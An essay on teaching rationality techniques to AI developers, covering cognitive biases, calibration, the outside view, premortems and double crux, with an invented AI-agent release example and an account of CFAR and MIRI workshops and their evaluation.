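# Rationality training for AI developers and its effect on how they weigh the risks of their work

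## What is rationality training, and why propose it for people who build AI?

Rationality training aims to make people's beliefs more accurate and their decisions better suited to their goals. Its teachers draw on probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of judgement. In a typical exercise, students estimate the probability that each of their answers is correct, then find out how often they were right.

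Since about 2011, some people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have proposed giving this training to AI developers, meaning the researchers, engineers and managers who build AI systems. They expect that developers who reason better will reassess the risks of what they build. The idea came from a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied much of the argument. Anna Salamon, who worked at MIRI and later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), turned it into a teaching programme.

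### Accurate belief and effective decision

"Rationality" covers two abilities. Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* separates epistemic rationality, which is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is systematically achieving one's values. Philosophers use the second term in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Epistemic rationality helps with instrumental rationality because people who are mistaken about the world often act against their own goals, as Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?* points out.

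What a developer should do about a risk depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. Suppose an engineer correctly estimates that a system has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. She will probably delay the release if she cares most about preventing harm, but pressing on may serve her goals very well if she cares most about being first. Even flawless training could leave two engineers with the same estimate and opposite plans. The proposal therefore has to assume that most developers already want to avoid a catastrophe and would go wrong mainly through misjudgement.

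### Measuring judgement and testing a course

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person makes 20 claims with 70% confidence, about 14 should be true. If only 10 are true, or 50%, the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Forecasters can easily be well calibrated without being informative. One who knows that half of all projects overrun can say 50% for every project and be perfectly calibrated. So researchers also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose one of two projects overruns. A forecaster who says 50% for both scores the average of (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)², which is 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% for the project that overruns and 20%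 for the other scores the average of (0.8 − 1)² and (0.2 − 0)², which is 0.04.

The Brier score works poorly for rare disasters, as a reader argued in the comments under Salamon's *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016). Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are about 0.98 and 1.00, almost identical, although the second forecaster was far more wrong. The commenter preferred a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 4.6 and 13.8.

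Debiasing is training or a procedure meant to reduce a known, systematic error of judgement. One technique is the outside view, which means estimating a case from the record of similar past cases before considering its own details. For example, a team that wants to know when it will finish a project starts with how long its last ten projects took. Another technique is the premortem, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why.

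Research on whether such teaching works uses a few technical terms. Transfer is the use of a trained skill outside the setting where it was taught, such as in a launch meeting rather than on a quiz. A randomised trial assigns people to training or no training by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the training. They often report the difference as an effect size, written d, which is the gap between the groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. If d = 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people.

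### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reasons that hardly anyone would choose to destroy the world, so if someone does destroy it, it will probably be by mistake. He argues that anyone who wants to prevent this should therefore study how people make mistakes. Psychologists had been doing so for decades in the "heuristics and biases" programme, which investigates the mental shortcuts people use (heuristics) and the systematic errors those shortcuts produce (biases).

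Experts can make such errors even in their own field. Yudkowsky cites a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it, though three or four should have. In another study, of 1,531 patients with a cough, physicians gave an average probability of 88% to the cases in which they were most confident of pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

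High stakes do not fix the problem either. Experimenters have paid people for accurate answers, in one case offering participants in China the equivalent of three months' salary, and have often found that the bias persists. Yudkowsky argues that people make these errors because they do not know how to do better, and that telling them humanity's survival depends on the answer would not teach them.

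He concludes that the same person should understand both the hazard and how judgement fails. He suspects that a scholar of bias who cannot read the equations could not check the work of physicists who know nothing of bias. Applied to AI, this is a reason to train the developers themselves instead of appointing psychologists to oversee them. He does not propose this in the chapter, which is addressed to people who estimate global risks. Its evidence comes from general psychology because, as he notes, no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed.

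In the chapter, Yudkowsky also describes how his own view changed. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. Later his worries reversed, and he came to see the more powerful technologies as the more difficult risks. Rationality training is meant to produce this kind of reversal in developers. But he credits the change to working through the problems in much greater detail, so his experience supports a seminar on AI risk as much as a course in reasoning.

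### Four errors in a developer's work

Four of the biases in the chapter are most relevant to someone judging her own AI project. None of the experiments behind them used AI developers, so what follows about developers is extrapolation.

Scope neglect is the failure to care more when more is at stake. In one study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, when the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, people were willing to pay four times as much to reduce the risk. A developer with the same habit might spend about a week testing a flaw whether it could hurt a thousand users or a hundred million.

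Overconfident people overestimate the probability that they are right. In a 1977 experiment on causes of death that Yudkowsky describes, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more frequent of two causes were right 73% of the time. They were wrong about 27 times as often as their odds implied. A developer who is "99% sure" that a safeguard will hold may be making the same error, and she is less likely to find out, because the failure has never happened and she has no score to learn from.

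The planning fallacy is overconfidence about schedules. Psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses estimated a realistic completion date and a date assuming everything went as badly as it could. On average they needed 55 days, 22 more than their realistic estimate and 7 more than their worst case. In a follow-up, only 45% of participants finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. If an AI project has a fixed launch date and leaves safety testing until last, each week of overrun leaves one week less for testing. A developer who assumes that a known safety problem will be solved by the time the system is powerful enough for it to matter is also estimating a schedule.

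Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe what they like, but whether it *compels* them to believe what they dislike. For example, a developer might question the test and ask for a replication when a result is worrying, but accept a reassuring result without checking it. Each check she makes may be sound, but her overall judgment is distorted because she checks only the worrying results.

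Biases can also make danger look larger. People judge detailed, vivid scenarios to be more probable than they are, and Yudkowsky complains about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. A good course should make a developer less worried if their fear of AI rested on such material. Yudkowsky adds that psychology cannot settle a technical dispute, because showing that somebody is biased does not show whether the system is safe.

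### From the argument to a grant

Jennifer Kahn reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that Yudkowsky had found people dismissive of AI risk and prone to muddled thinking about it, and that Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this (quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*). The work moved from diagnosis to teaching in July 2011, when the founders of the Center for Applied Rationality drew up its articles of incorporation as a non-profit. They first called it the Feynman Foundation and gave it its current name a year later.

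That origin leaves it unclear whether the training was meant to stop people dismissing AI risk, which fixes the conclusion in advance, or to make their beliefs more accurate, whatever they concluded. By December 2016 Salamon firmly favoured accuracy. She wrote that AI safety was held back more by "collective epistemology", roughly how well a community forms its beliefs, than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". One commenter, sympathetic to both aims, still feared that an organisation openly devoted to AI safety would press its students to accept the cause instead of thinking it through. The AI researchers and project managers whom Salamon named as her audience were those "who care", which leaves out the dismissive people with whom the effort began.

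The fullest statement of the proposal for AI researchers is a short grant abstract. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, recommended $111,757 for a project led by Salamon. The abstract appears in the institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023) and in Kumar's *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (2016). Salamon argued that AI researchers must be able to reason carefully about the risks of AI and about alignment, the problem of keeping a superintelligent system true to human values. She wrote that even people with very high IQs have many biases that are especially likely to affect their judgement of alignment, and that leaders in the young field had found that studying these biases and practising against them was crucial to progress. She therefore proposed a workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising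 AI students, with continued contact afterwards so that the skills would spread.

The claim about very intelligent people fits the record of the engineers and physicians, though expertise and IQ are different things. The further claim that their biases are *especially* likely to distort judgement of alignment goes beyond the 2008 chapter. The field's leaders had taken up both the study of bias and the concern about AI, so their testimony cannot show that one led to the other. Salamon's abstract mentions no plan to measure whether the students' judgement changed. The institute listed the award under conference and education grants, and workshops for AI researchers followed.

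### What has to go right

Training changes what a person is able to do, while rules and incentives change what she must do or what she gains by doing it. Teaching engineers to estimate the chance of a failure is training, and forbidding any release without an outside review is a rule. If an engineer sees the risk clearly and ships anyway because her bonus depends on it, she isn't making an error that a course could correct. Some measures combine training and rules. A premortem is a debiasing technique, but a manager who requires one before every launch has also made a rule, which stays in force even if people forget their training.

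Training alone can change a project only if a developer learns the skill, uses it at work, applies it to her own project, reaches a different conclusion about that project, and acts on that conclusion.

Learning is the best documented of these, but even there the gains can be partial. In one experiment that Yudkowsky reports, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question. Before training, 34% of the answers fell outside their ranges. After feedback and a long explanation of calibration, 19% did, compared with the 2% expected of a well-calibrated person. The participants were also answering the same kind of question they had trained on, and an experimenter asked them for a range, which may not happen at work.

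A developer who uses the skill at work can apply it to a rival's paper or a colleague's schedule but not to her own project. Yudkowsky warned that people who look for flaws in reasoning selectively become worse off with every new flaw they learn to spot. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on students reading political arguments, in which the more knowledgeable students were more prone to favour their own side because they knew more that they could use against the other.

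A developer who examines her own work honestly may find that her first estimate of the risks was sound, or that the evidence is too weak to change it. The course has then succeeded as training in accuracy, even though the project continues as before.

Even if she changes her mind, the plan may stay the same, because she lacks the authority to alter it or because she sees that no one else seems alarmed. The chapter describes a classic experiment in which smoke seeped under the door of a room. Of the people sitting alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

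The chance of completing all five steps is the product of the chances of completing each one. If 80% of people who reach each step complete it, about 33% get to the end. At 50% a step, about 3% do. These rates are invented for illustration, but people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all occur, a bias that Yudkowsky's chapter also describes. At the lower rate, one or two of the 45 students in the 2015 proposal would act differently, at a cost of roughly $80,000 in grant money for each person who did. That could be money well spent if one of them came to run a large AI project, but not if none of them ever had a say in one.

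## How would the taught techniques change a decision about an AI project?

An invented example shows what each technique can do. A company has built an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as booking travel and paying bills through its users' accounts. The team must decide whether to release the agent now or test it for three more months. The team first guesses that the agent has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, such as emptying thousands of accounts, which would cost everyone affected a total of $400 million. Delay would cost the company $20 million, and the team expects the extra testing to halve the risk.

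The team can use these figures to work out how high the risk must be for delay to be worthwhile. If the probability of damage is p, delay prevents an average loss of p × 0.5 × $400 million, or $200 million × p. That exceeds the $20 million cost of delay when p is above 10%. At the first guess of 1%, the company would spend $20 million to prevent an average loss of $2 million, so release would be the better choice.

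Deciding by averages makes sense for a company that makes many such decisions. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people who treat each decision as unique forecast too optimistically, because they ignore how past plans turned out, and are too cautious about single gambles, because they forget that risks even out over many of them. But caution is not an error if one loss would bankrupt the company or do harm that later successes could not make up for. A team facing that kind of loss should delay even when the risk is well below 10%.

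### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, saw the first error in one of his own projects. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking each member to write down privately how long the draft would take. The estimates centred on two years, and none exceeded two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

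Kahneman calls the team's first estimates the inside view, because the team had extrapolated from its own plan and the chapters it had already written. The outside view starts from similar past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster uses how often the outcome occurred in those cases as a baseline, then adjusts it.

In the invented example, the team finds 20 earlier releases of similar agents, 3 of which led to serious damage, a raw rate of 15%. Because the record is short, the team adds one imaginary release with damage and one without, which gives (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18%. This correction, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the record. If none of the 20 releases had led to serious damage, the rule would give about 4.5% rather than zero. At 18%, a delay costing $20 million prevents an average loss of about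 $36 million, so the outside view favours delay.

The team may reply that its safeguards are better than those of earlier agents. It can legitimately adjust for that, but the safeguards would have to remove about 45% of the earlier releases' risk to bring the estimate from 18% to below 10%. The team can look for evidence of an improvement that large. It could also combine its first guess with the record, in which case the result depends on how much weight the guess deserves. If the guess gets as much weight as a record of 10 releases, the combined estimate is (3 + 0.1)/(20 + 10), or 10.3%, and delay is still slightly better. If it gets as much weight as 100 releases, the estimate falls to 3.3% and the team should release. A few months' work on one agent seems unlikely to justify the larger weight.

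Kahneman's team finished its book eight years later, close to what Fox's figures implied, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), the reference text for people who attend CFAR's workshops, cites research in which people predicted more accurately after considering how long similar tasks had taken. That research is about schedules, whereas the AI team wants the probability of an accident.

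A team that knows the record may still disregard it after hearing a good story. In *The outside view*, Collins describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) in which people chose between treatments for a fictitious disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient who did well, 90% of participants chose it, but only 39% did when the patient in the story did badly. A memorable account of one smooth launch could likewise lead the AI team to disregard its 18% figure.

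### Choosing the comparison cases

Kahneman's claim for the method has a condition: it gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". The AI team could defend several classes, and they lead to different decisions. These figures are also invented:

| Comparison cases | Serious incidents | Estimated risk | Average loss that delay prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
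| All of the company's software updates | 4 in 100 | 5% | $10 million | Release |
| AI agents from any company | 3 in 20 | 18% | $36 million | Delay |
| AI agents that can make payments | 2 in 5 | 43% | $86 million | Delay |
| AI agents as capable as this one | None released yet | 50% | $100 million | Delay |

A product manager who wants to launch can cite the hundred software updates, and a worried engineer can cite the five payment agents, without either misreporting anything. The outside view should restrain motivated reasoning, but people can still choose the cases that support the conclusion they want. A course could make this worse by teaching people to trust a number because it comes from a reference class.

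It helps if the team agrees what makes a case similar before anyone looks up how the cases turned out, and if someone with no stake in the launch date selects them. The team can also calculate the answer for every defensible class. If all the answers fall on the same side of 10%, the choice of class does not affect the decision. Otherwise, the decision depends on a judgement about similarity, which the team should debate openly.

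Fox could describe other curriculum teams because he knew several of them well, but an AI team can count only the incidents that other companies have noticed and disclosed, so its estimate of 3 in 20 may be too low.

The bottom row of the table covers a technology with no close precedent. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. That figure comes entirely from the two imaginary releases, so it would be the same for any technology with no cases. Planners of roads and railways seldom have this problem. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommends forecasting from comparable projects, alongside traditional methods, for "non-routine projects", but even a bridge that is unusual for its city resembles many bridges elsewhere.

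One remedy is to break the event into parts that do have precedents. Suppose the team puts the chance that criminals will attack the agent at 90%, the chance that an attack gets through at 40%, and the chance that a successful attack causes serious damage before anyone shuts the agent down at 30%. These invented figures multiply to about 11%, barely enough to justify delay. If the last figure were 25%, the result would be 9%, too low to justify delay. The team would at least know to focus on how fast it can shut the agent down. The estimate still leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought to include.

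A company can also build its own record by running small pilots. Under Laplace's rule, nine comparable pilots without an incident bring the estimated chance of an incident in the next one to just below 10%. But a pilot with 50 users may not attract the criminals that a launch to millions would, and no company can build a record for a disaster that could happen only once.

### The premortem

The premortem, described in Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), helps a team find overlooked ways its project could fail. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been listed.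 Afterwards the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein, a psychologist who advises organisations, thinks projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. In one session on software for military air-campaign planners, a team member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

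CFAR teaches a version for individuals called Murphyjitsu. The planner outlines concrete steps, imagines that months have passed with little progress, and notices how surprised she feels. If she isn't shocked, she works out what probably went wrong, changes the plan to prevent it, and repeats the exercise until failure would shock her. Sabien reports strong anecdotal support for the whole procedure but no formal research on it.

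Researchers have studied the group version more, though not much. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 study behind this claim gave about 30% more reasons, and that the study did not assess whether those reasons were good.

The best test for an AI team's purposes is Gallop and Bischoff (2016). According to Collins, the study randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams that used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, based on a real project, to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges who did not know which method a team had used found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the premortem teams' lists. Those teams were also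 better at spotting the serious problems that the real project had missed. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the premortem was superior in three of the study's hypothesis tests.

Other experiments measured confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined the plan's failure lost more confidence in it than the others (d = 0.81). In an earlier experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons, but they also regained the most after proposing solutions.

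Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident already. Explaining how an imaginary event happened tends to make it seem more likely, so a premortem could also make a sound plan look shaky. Even when a premortem reduces overconfidence, it may not lead people to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own success at health goals and word puzzles. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An AI developer might similarly write "criminals attacked our users" when "we skipped the security tests" would be as accurate and more useful.

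In the release example, suppose the premortem reveals a flaw in the agent that the team can fix for $1 million, cutting the risk by a quarter. The fix would reduce the average loss by about $18 million, so the team should make it. Even after the fix, the risk is nearly 14%, so delaying the release is still worth the cost.

Advocates of the premortem generally expect it to improve a plan rather than stop it. Koller and Lovallo explain that teams hold premortems after deciding to go ahead, to reduce risks and not to reopen the decision. In a joint interview with Klein, quoted in ManagementSite's *Kun je vertrouwen op je Intuïtie?*, Kahneman guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted "won't cause it to be abandoned", but that people would probably improve the plan. An AI team that wants to reconsider a release would have to hold the exercise earlier. Its members might then be less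 candid, because every doubt they raised would count against the release.

Candour may also depend on secrecy. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, feared that leaks would undermine support for a strategy and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken it, so they worked quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. AI companies may have a similar worry, because a list of ways a product could hurt people would interest journalists and lawyers. But without a record, nobody can check later whether the team dealt with the problems it found.

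### Forecasts in numbers

A written forecast needs a number because people interpret the same words differently. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to call an event a "serious possibility". When he asked what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two engineers on the AI team could both sign a report calling the risk "low" while one meant 1% and the other 15%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold for delay. If they write their numbers down separately before any discussion, as Kahneman's team did, the team can see the disagreement before the most senior person speaks.

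Scoring the forecasts is harder. If the company releases the agent and nothing goes wrong, the person who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the person who said 18% gets 0.03, so the first looks better. But a release without problems was likely even if 18% was right. If each forecaster had given the same answer for all 20 releases, their average Brier scores would differ only modestly, at 0.147 and 0.128. Their logarithmic scores would differ more clearly, at 0.70 and 0.43.

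The team can learn faster from smaller events. Its members could predict whether outside testers will, within two weeks, trick the agent into paying a stranger, or whether more than 1% of pilot users will report a payment they did not authorise. After dozens of such predictions over a few months, the team would see who is overconfident. Trials of forecasting training also rely on questions that resolve fairly soon. Someone who predicts test results well may still be poor at judging rare disasters, but her record would be a better reason to trust her than her seniority.

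### Double crux

Once people have stated their numbers, they have to deal with their disagreement. Double crux is CFAR's procedure for doing this between two people. A crux is a belief that supports someone's conclusion, so she might change her mind if it proved false. A double crux is another statement the two people disagree about, and it could change either person's mind.

Suppose the product lead puts the risk at 1% and the security engineer puts it at 18%. Following the steps in Sabien's handbook, they first replace "Is the agent safe?" with a more specific question, such as "Should we release it on 1 March?" Each lists the beliefs behind their answer, and they compare lists. The product lead believes the agent will ignore instructions that criminals hide in web pages, and the security engineer doubts it. Each then imagines being wrong about this and checks whether they would change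 their mind about the release. If either would not, they look for another belief they disagree on. If both would, they have found something to test, and they can agree that the company will delay if outside testers trick the agent into paying a stranger, and release if the testers fail. Sabien counts agreement on such if-then statements as success, even if they still disagree about the facts.

A good test can change the estimate a lot. Suppose testers' attacks would succeed 90% of the time against an agent that would go on to cause serious damage, and 20% of the time against one that would not. If the team's initial estimate is 18%, a successful attack raises it to 50% and a failed one lowers it to about 3%. Either result settles the argument over whether the risk is above a 10% threshold.

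The evidence for double crux is weak. CFAR gave it the lowest of its five confidence ratings, "preliminary/tentative", and in 2021 Sabien wrote that it had not yet been formally studied. He reasons that if two moral, intelligent people disagree, they must hold different underlying beliefs. Some of those beliefs may be about what is right, which no test can settle. For example, the conversation could reveal that the product lead's crux is that the company isn't responsible for what criminals do with its product.

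### Stopping conditions written in advance

A better estimate may not be enough to change a decision, as Kahneman's team found. Its members learned that they faced a 40% chance of failure and at least six more years of work, which none of them would have accepted at the start. They debated for a few minutes and carried on. By the time the book was ready, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it. If they had agreed beforehand to quit once the expected time exceeded, say, four years, they would have had to either stop when they heard Fox's estimate or openly break their own rule.

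The nearest technique in CFAR's curriculum is the trigger-action plan, a commitment of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". A person chooses a goal, picks a trigger she cannot miss, decides on an action, and rehearses the link between the trigger and the action. CFAR gives the technique its highest rating, "established and confirmed". Sabien cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which people who made such plans outperformed comparison groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

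Those studies tested whether people carry out their own intentions, including health goals. They do not show that a company would cancel a profitable launch because of a plan it wrote down six months earlier. Sabien's advice to keep the planned action small could also make the plan too weak to delay a launch. He suggests that someone who wants to exercise more should plan to *look* at the stairs on entering a building, because climbing them takes more willpower. An AI team following this advice might write, "if a tester tricks the agent into paying a stranger, we will hold a meeting". The team would probably hold the meeting, but the people who want to launch could then argue against a delay. "We will postpone the launch by three months" leaves less room for argument, but the team would be more tempted to break that promise.

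### Whose losses count

A stopping condition based on risk needs a threshold, and 10% is correct only if the team counts the full $400 million in harm. Suppose the company would bear only $100 million of that, in refunds, fines and lost customers, and its users and their banks would bear the rest. If the team counts only the company's losses, delay is worthwhile when the risk is above 20/(100 × 0.5), or 40%. At a risk of 18%, the company would spend $20 million on the delay to save itself an average of $9 million, so release is the better choice again.

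The team took the outside view, accepted the higher probability and did the arithmetic correctly. Training can correct a team's probability estimate, but it does not determine whose losses the team includes in the calculation.

Better estimates can still change a self-interested decision if they change the estimated risk enough. The estimate based on the five payment agents is 43%, and a successful attack by the testers would put it at 50%. Either figure would justify delay on the company's losses alone. At 18%, delay is justified only if the team counts at least $220 million of harm, made up of the company's own $100 million and at least $120 million of the $300 million that falls on others. A team that cared enough about its users would count that much without being required to. A law that made the company pay at least $120 million of the losses to others would lead to the same delay, even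 if nobody on the team changed their mind about the risk.

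## What happened when AI researchers were taught rationality?

CFAR ran three programmes for current and potential AI researchers: a summer fellowship in 2015, a single workshop in 2016, and a series of free workshops from 2018 to early 2020. It mainly ran "mainline" workshops, which were general reasoning courses that lasted about four days. *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) puts total attendance at CFAR's longer programmes at about 1,900, counting some people more than once.

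Concern about AI influenced CFAR's teaching from the start, though CFAR did not always say so. Salamon has since explained that the short courses of 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of MIRI, included a class or two on AI safety. The staff then dropped the subject from the official curriculum, but it still affected whom she admitted and what she wanted to teach. She wanted a class on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk.

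### Who came and what they learned

CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows program for MIRI from 7 to 26 July 2015. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a later assessment by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, which described the program as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". People who apply for a fellowship at MIRI probably take AI risk seriously already, so the number who joined its staff does not show whether the teaching changed anyone's judgement.

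The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant for a workshop of 45 AI students seems to have funded "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), a workshop held in September 2016. Rice and Naik, who compiled the timeline, wondered whether the grant had paid for this fellowship, but the institute paid the money on 1 September 2015, five weeks after the fellowship ended, and Salamon had proposed a workshop for 2016. A member of CFAR's staff later described CFAR for ML as a one-off experiment funded by a grant from the institute. Participants took most of the standard CFAR course and then spent an extra day discussing AI alignment. About 23 people seem to have attended, roughly half the number proposed.

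CFAR and MIRI began a longer series, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), in February 2018. They held eight workshops that year and about nine a year after that until early 2020, each with around 15 participants. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the four-day programme combined reasoning techniques similar to CFAR's with sessions on forecasting, the technical problems of AI safety and possible research directions. MIRI charged nothing and paid for travel from anywhere in the world. The pandemic interrupted the series, and as of 2023 MIRI was not planning more workshops.

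MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit these problems, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style that borrows heavily from mathematics. One participant found that most of the others at his workshop were computer scientists or mathematicians. One was writing a doctorate on AI safety, while others knew almost nothing about the subject and had come out of curiosity. Many of them may therefore have had no AI project to reconsider. A workshop like this could lead someone to take up safety research, but it was not a good test of whether training makes developers reassess what they are building.

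### A workshop that was also a job interview

That participant, a specialist in logic, had applied for a job at MIRI in 2019. After two phone interviews, MIRI paid him to complete a 14-hour programming task and invited him to an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to hire him. He later published a long account of it, and several staff members replied.

At a workshop on AI risk, instructors taught small groups techniques such as double crux and spotting "question substitution", in which a person answers an easier question than the one asked. Participants then practised on a problem about AI or one in their own lives. One participant chose his own life because he did not know how to begin thinking about AI. Participants could therefore learn the techniques without applying them to AI.

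In other sessions, instructors invited disagreement. One compared the computing power of the world's machines with that of brains, and argued that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a person and might soon simulate the whole of evolution. He then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. The applicant thought it ignored how hard it is to make any program work, because someone would have to design such a simulation and nobody had. The exercise depended on people saying what they really thought, but he gave only a shorter objection, partly because he found his full answer hard to put into words and partly because he thought it would probably not help him get the job.

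He spoke more freely in private. After the class on double crux, he asked the staff why they expected human-level AI. One said that the field was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. He also heard that if progress stalled, researchers could get there by simulating a brain. He doubted that companies or universities would pay for decades of basic research without quick returns, and he concluded that they disagreed mainly because he was far more pessimistic about the future of science. Double crux is meant to uncover this kind of underlying disagreement, but he was not sure the class had helped him find it. One staff member told him that his questions showed he did not understand the risk, and he left still doubting that it was as high as the staff believed.

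MIRI turned the applicant down a few days later. In response to his account, the recruiter said he had thought the applicant was a strong programmer with too little background in AI safety, and that the workshop had confirmed this. He also said the account misinterpreted some of what people had said, and that he believed he had warned applicants the situation could be awkward. The applicant acknowledged that he might have misremembered and said he had enjoyed the workshop overall. Salamon wrote that AIRCS was partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, but that she hoped participants would go into many kinds of AI safety work. She said that in conversation she tried to respond to people's questions without worrying too much about which way they changed their minds.

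This is one person's account, and most participants were not waiting for a job offer. Still, it shows why the organisers' own records could mislead them. The applicant had to fill in a feedback form while MIRI was still deciding whether to hire him, so he had a reason to be polite. Counting how many participants later took jobs in AI safety would not show the training's effect either, because the organisers were also selecting people for such jobs. Someone who attended CFAR for ML commented that he had left similarly confused. A well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI had a better experience. He had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked on computer scientists like himself.

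### What CFAR measured

CFAR's most detailed evaluation covers its mainline workshops. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys, a CFAR research associate, surveyed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015, before the first summer fellowship began. He asked participants to fill in one survey about a week before their workshop and another about a year after. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was 27.

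There was no control group. Of the 24 outcomes in Keys's summary, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount. If nothing had changed, about one of the 24 would have appeared significant by chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the pattern. The outcomes most relevant to someone's work and reasoning were:

| Outcome | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
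| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | Yes |
| Puzzle testing disjunctive reasoning | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases and self-improvement | 0.02 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

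Most of the significant changes were in how people described themselves. The largest was in approaches to projects, measured by four questions about how often people plan specific tasks, think ahead about obstacles, find out what happened to others who tried similar projects, and finish what they start. The score for obstacles rose most (d = 0.48), and this was also the habit the workshop taught most directly. Keys put less weight on this result because the workshop may have taught people that planning for obstacles is the "right answer". Finding out about similar projects was the only one of the four habits that did not rise significantly. It is the closest to the outside view, and the habit a developer would most need to correct an optimistic estimate of risk.

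Keys tried to test for biases directly, with survey questions on calibration, anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate) and framing (answering differently when the same choice is worded differently). To keep people from improving through practice, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. But he could not detect any of these biases in the sample as a whole, so he could not have seen the workshop reduce them. Either the participants were less biased than most people or there were too few questions to detect their biases.

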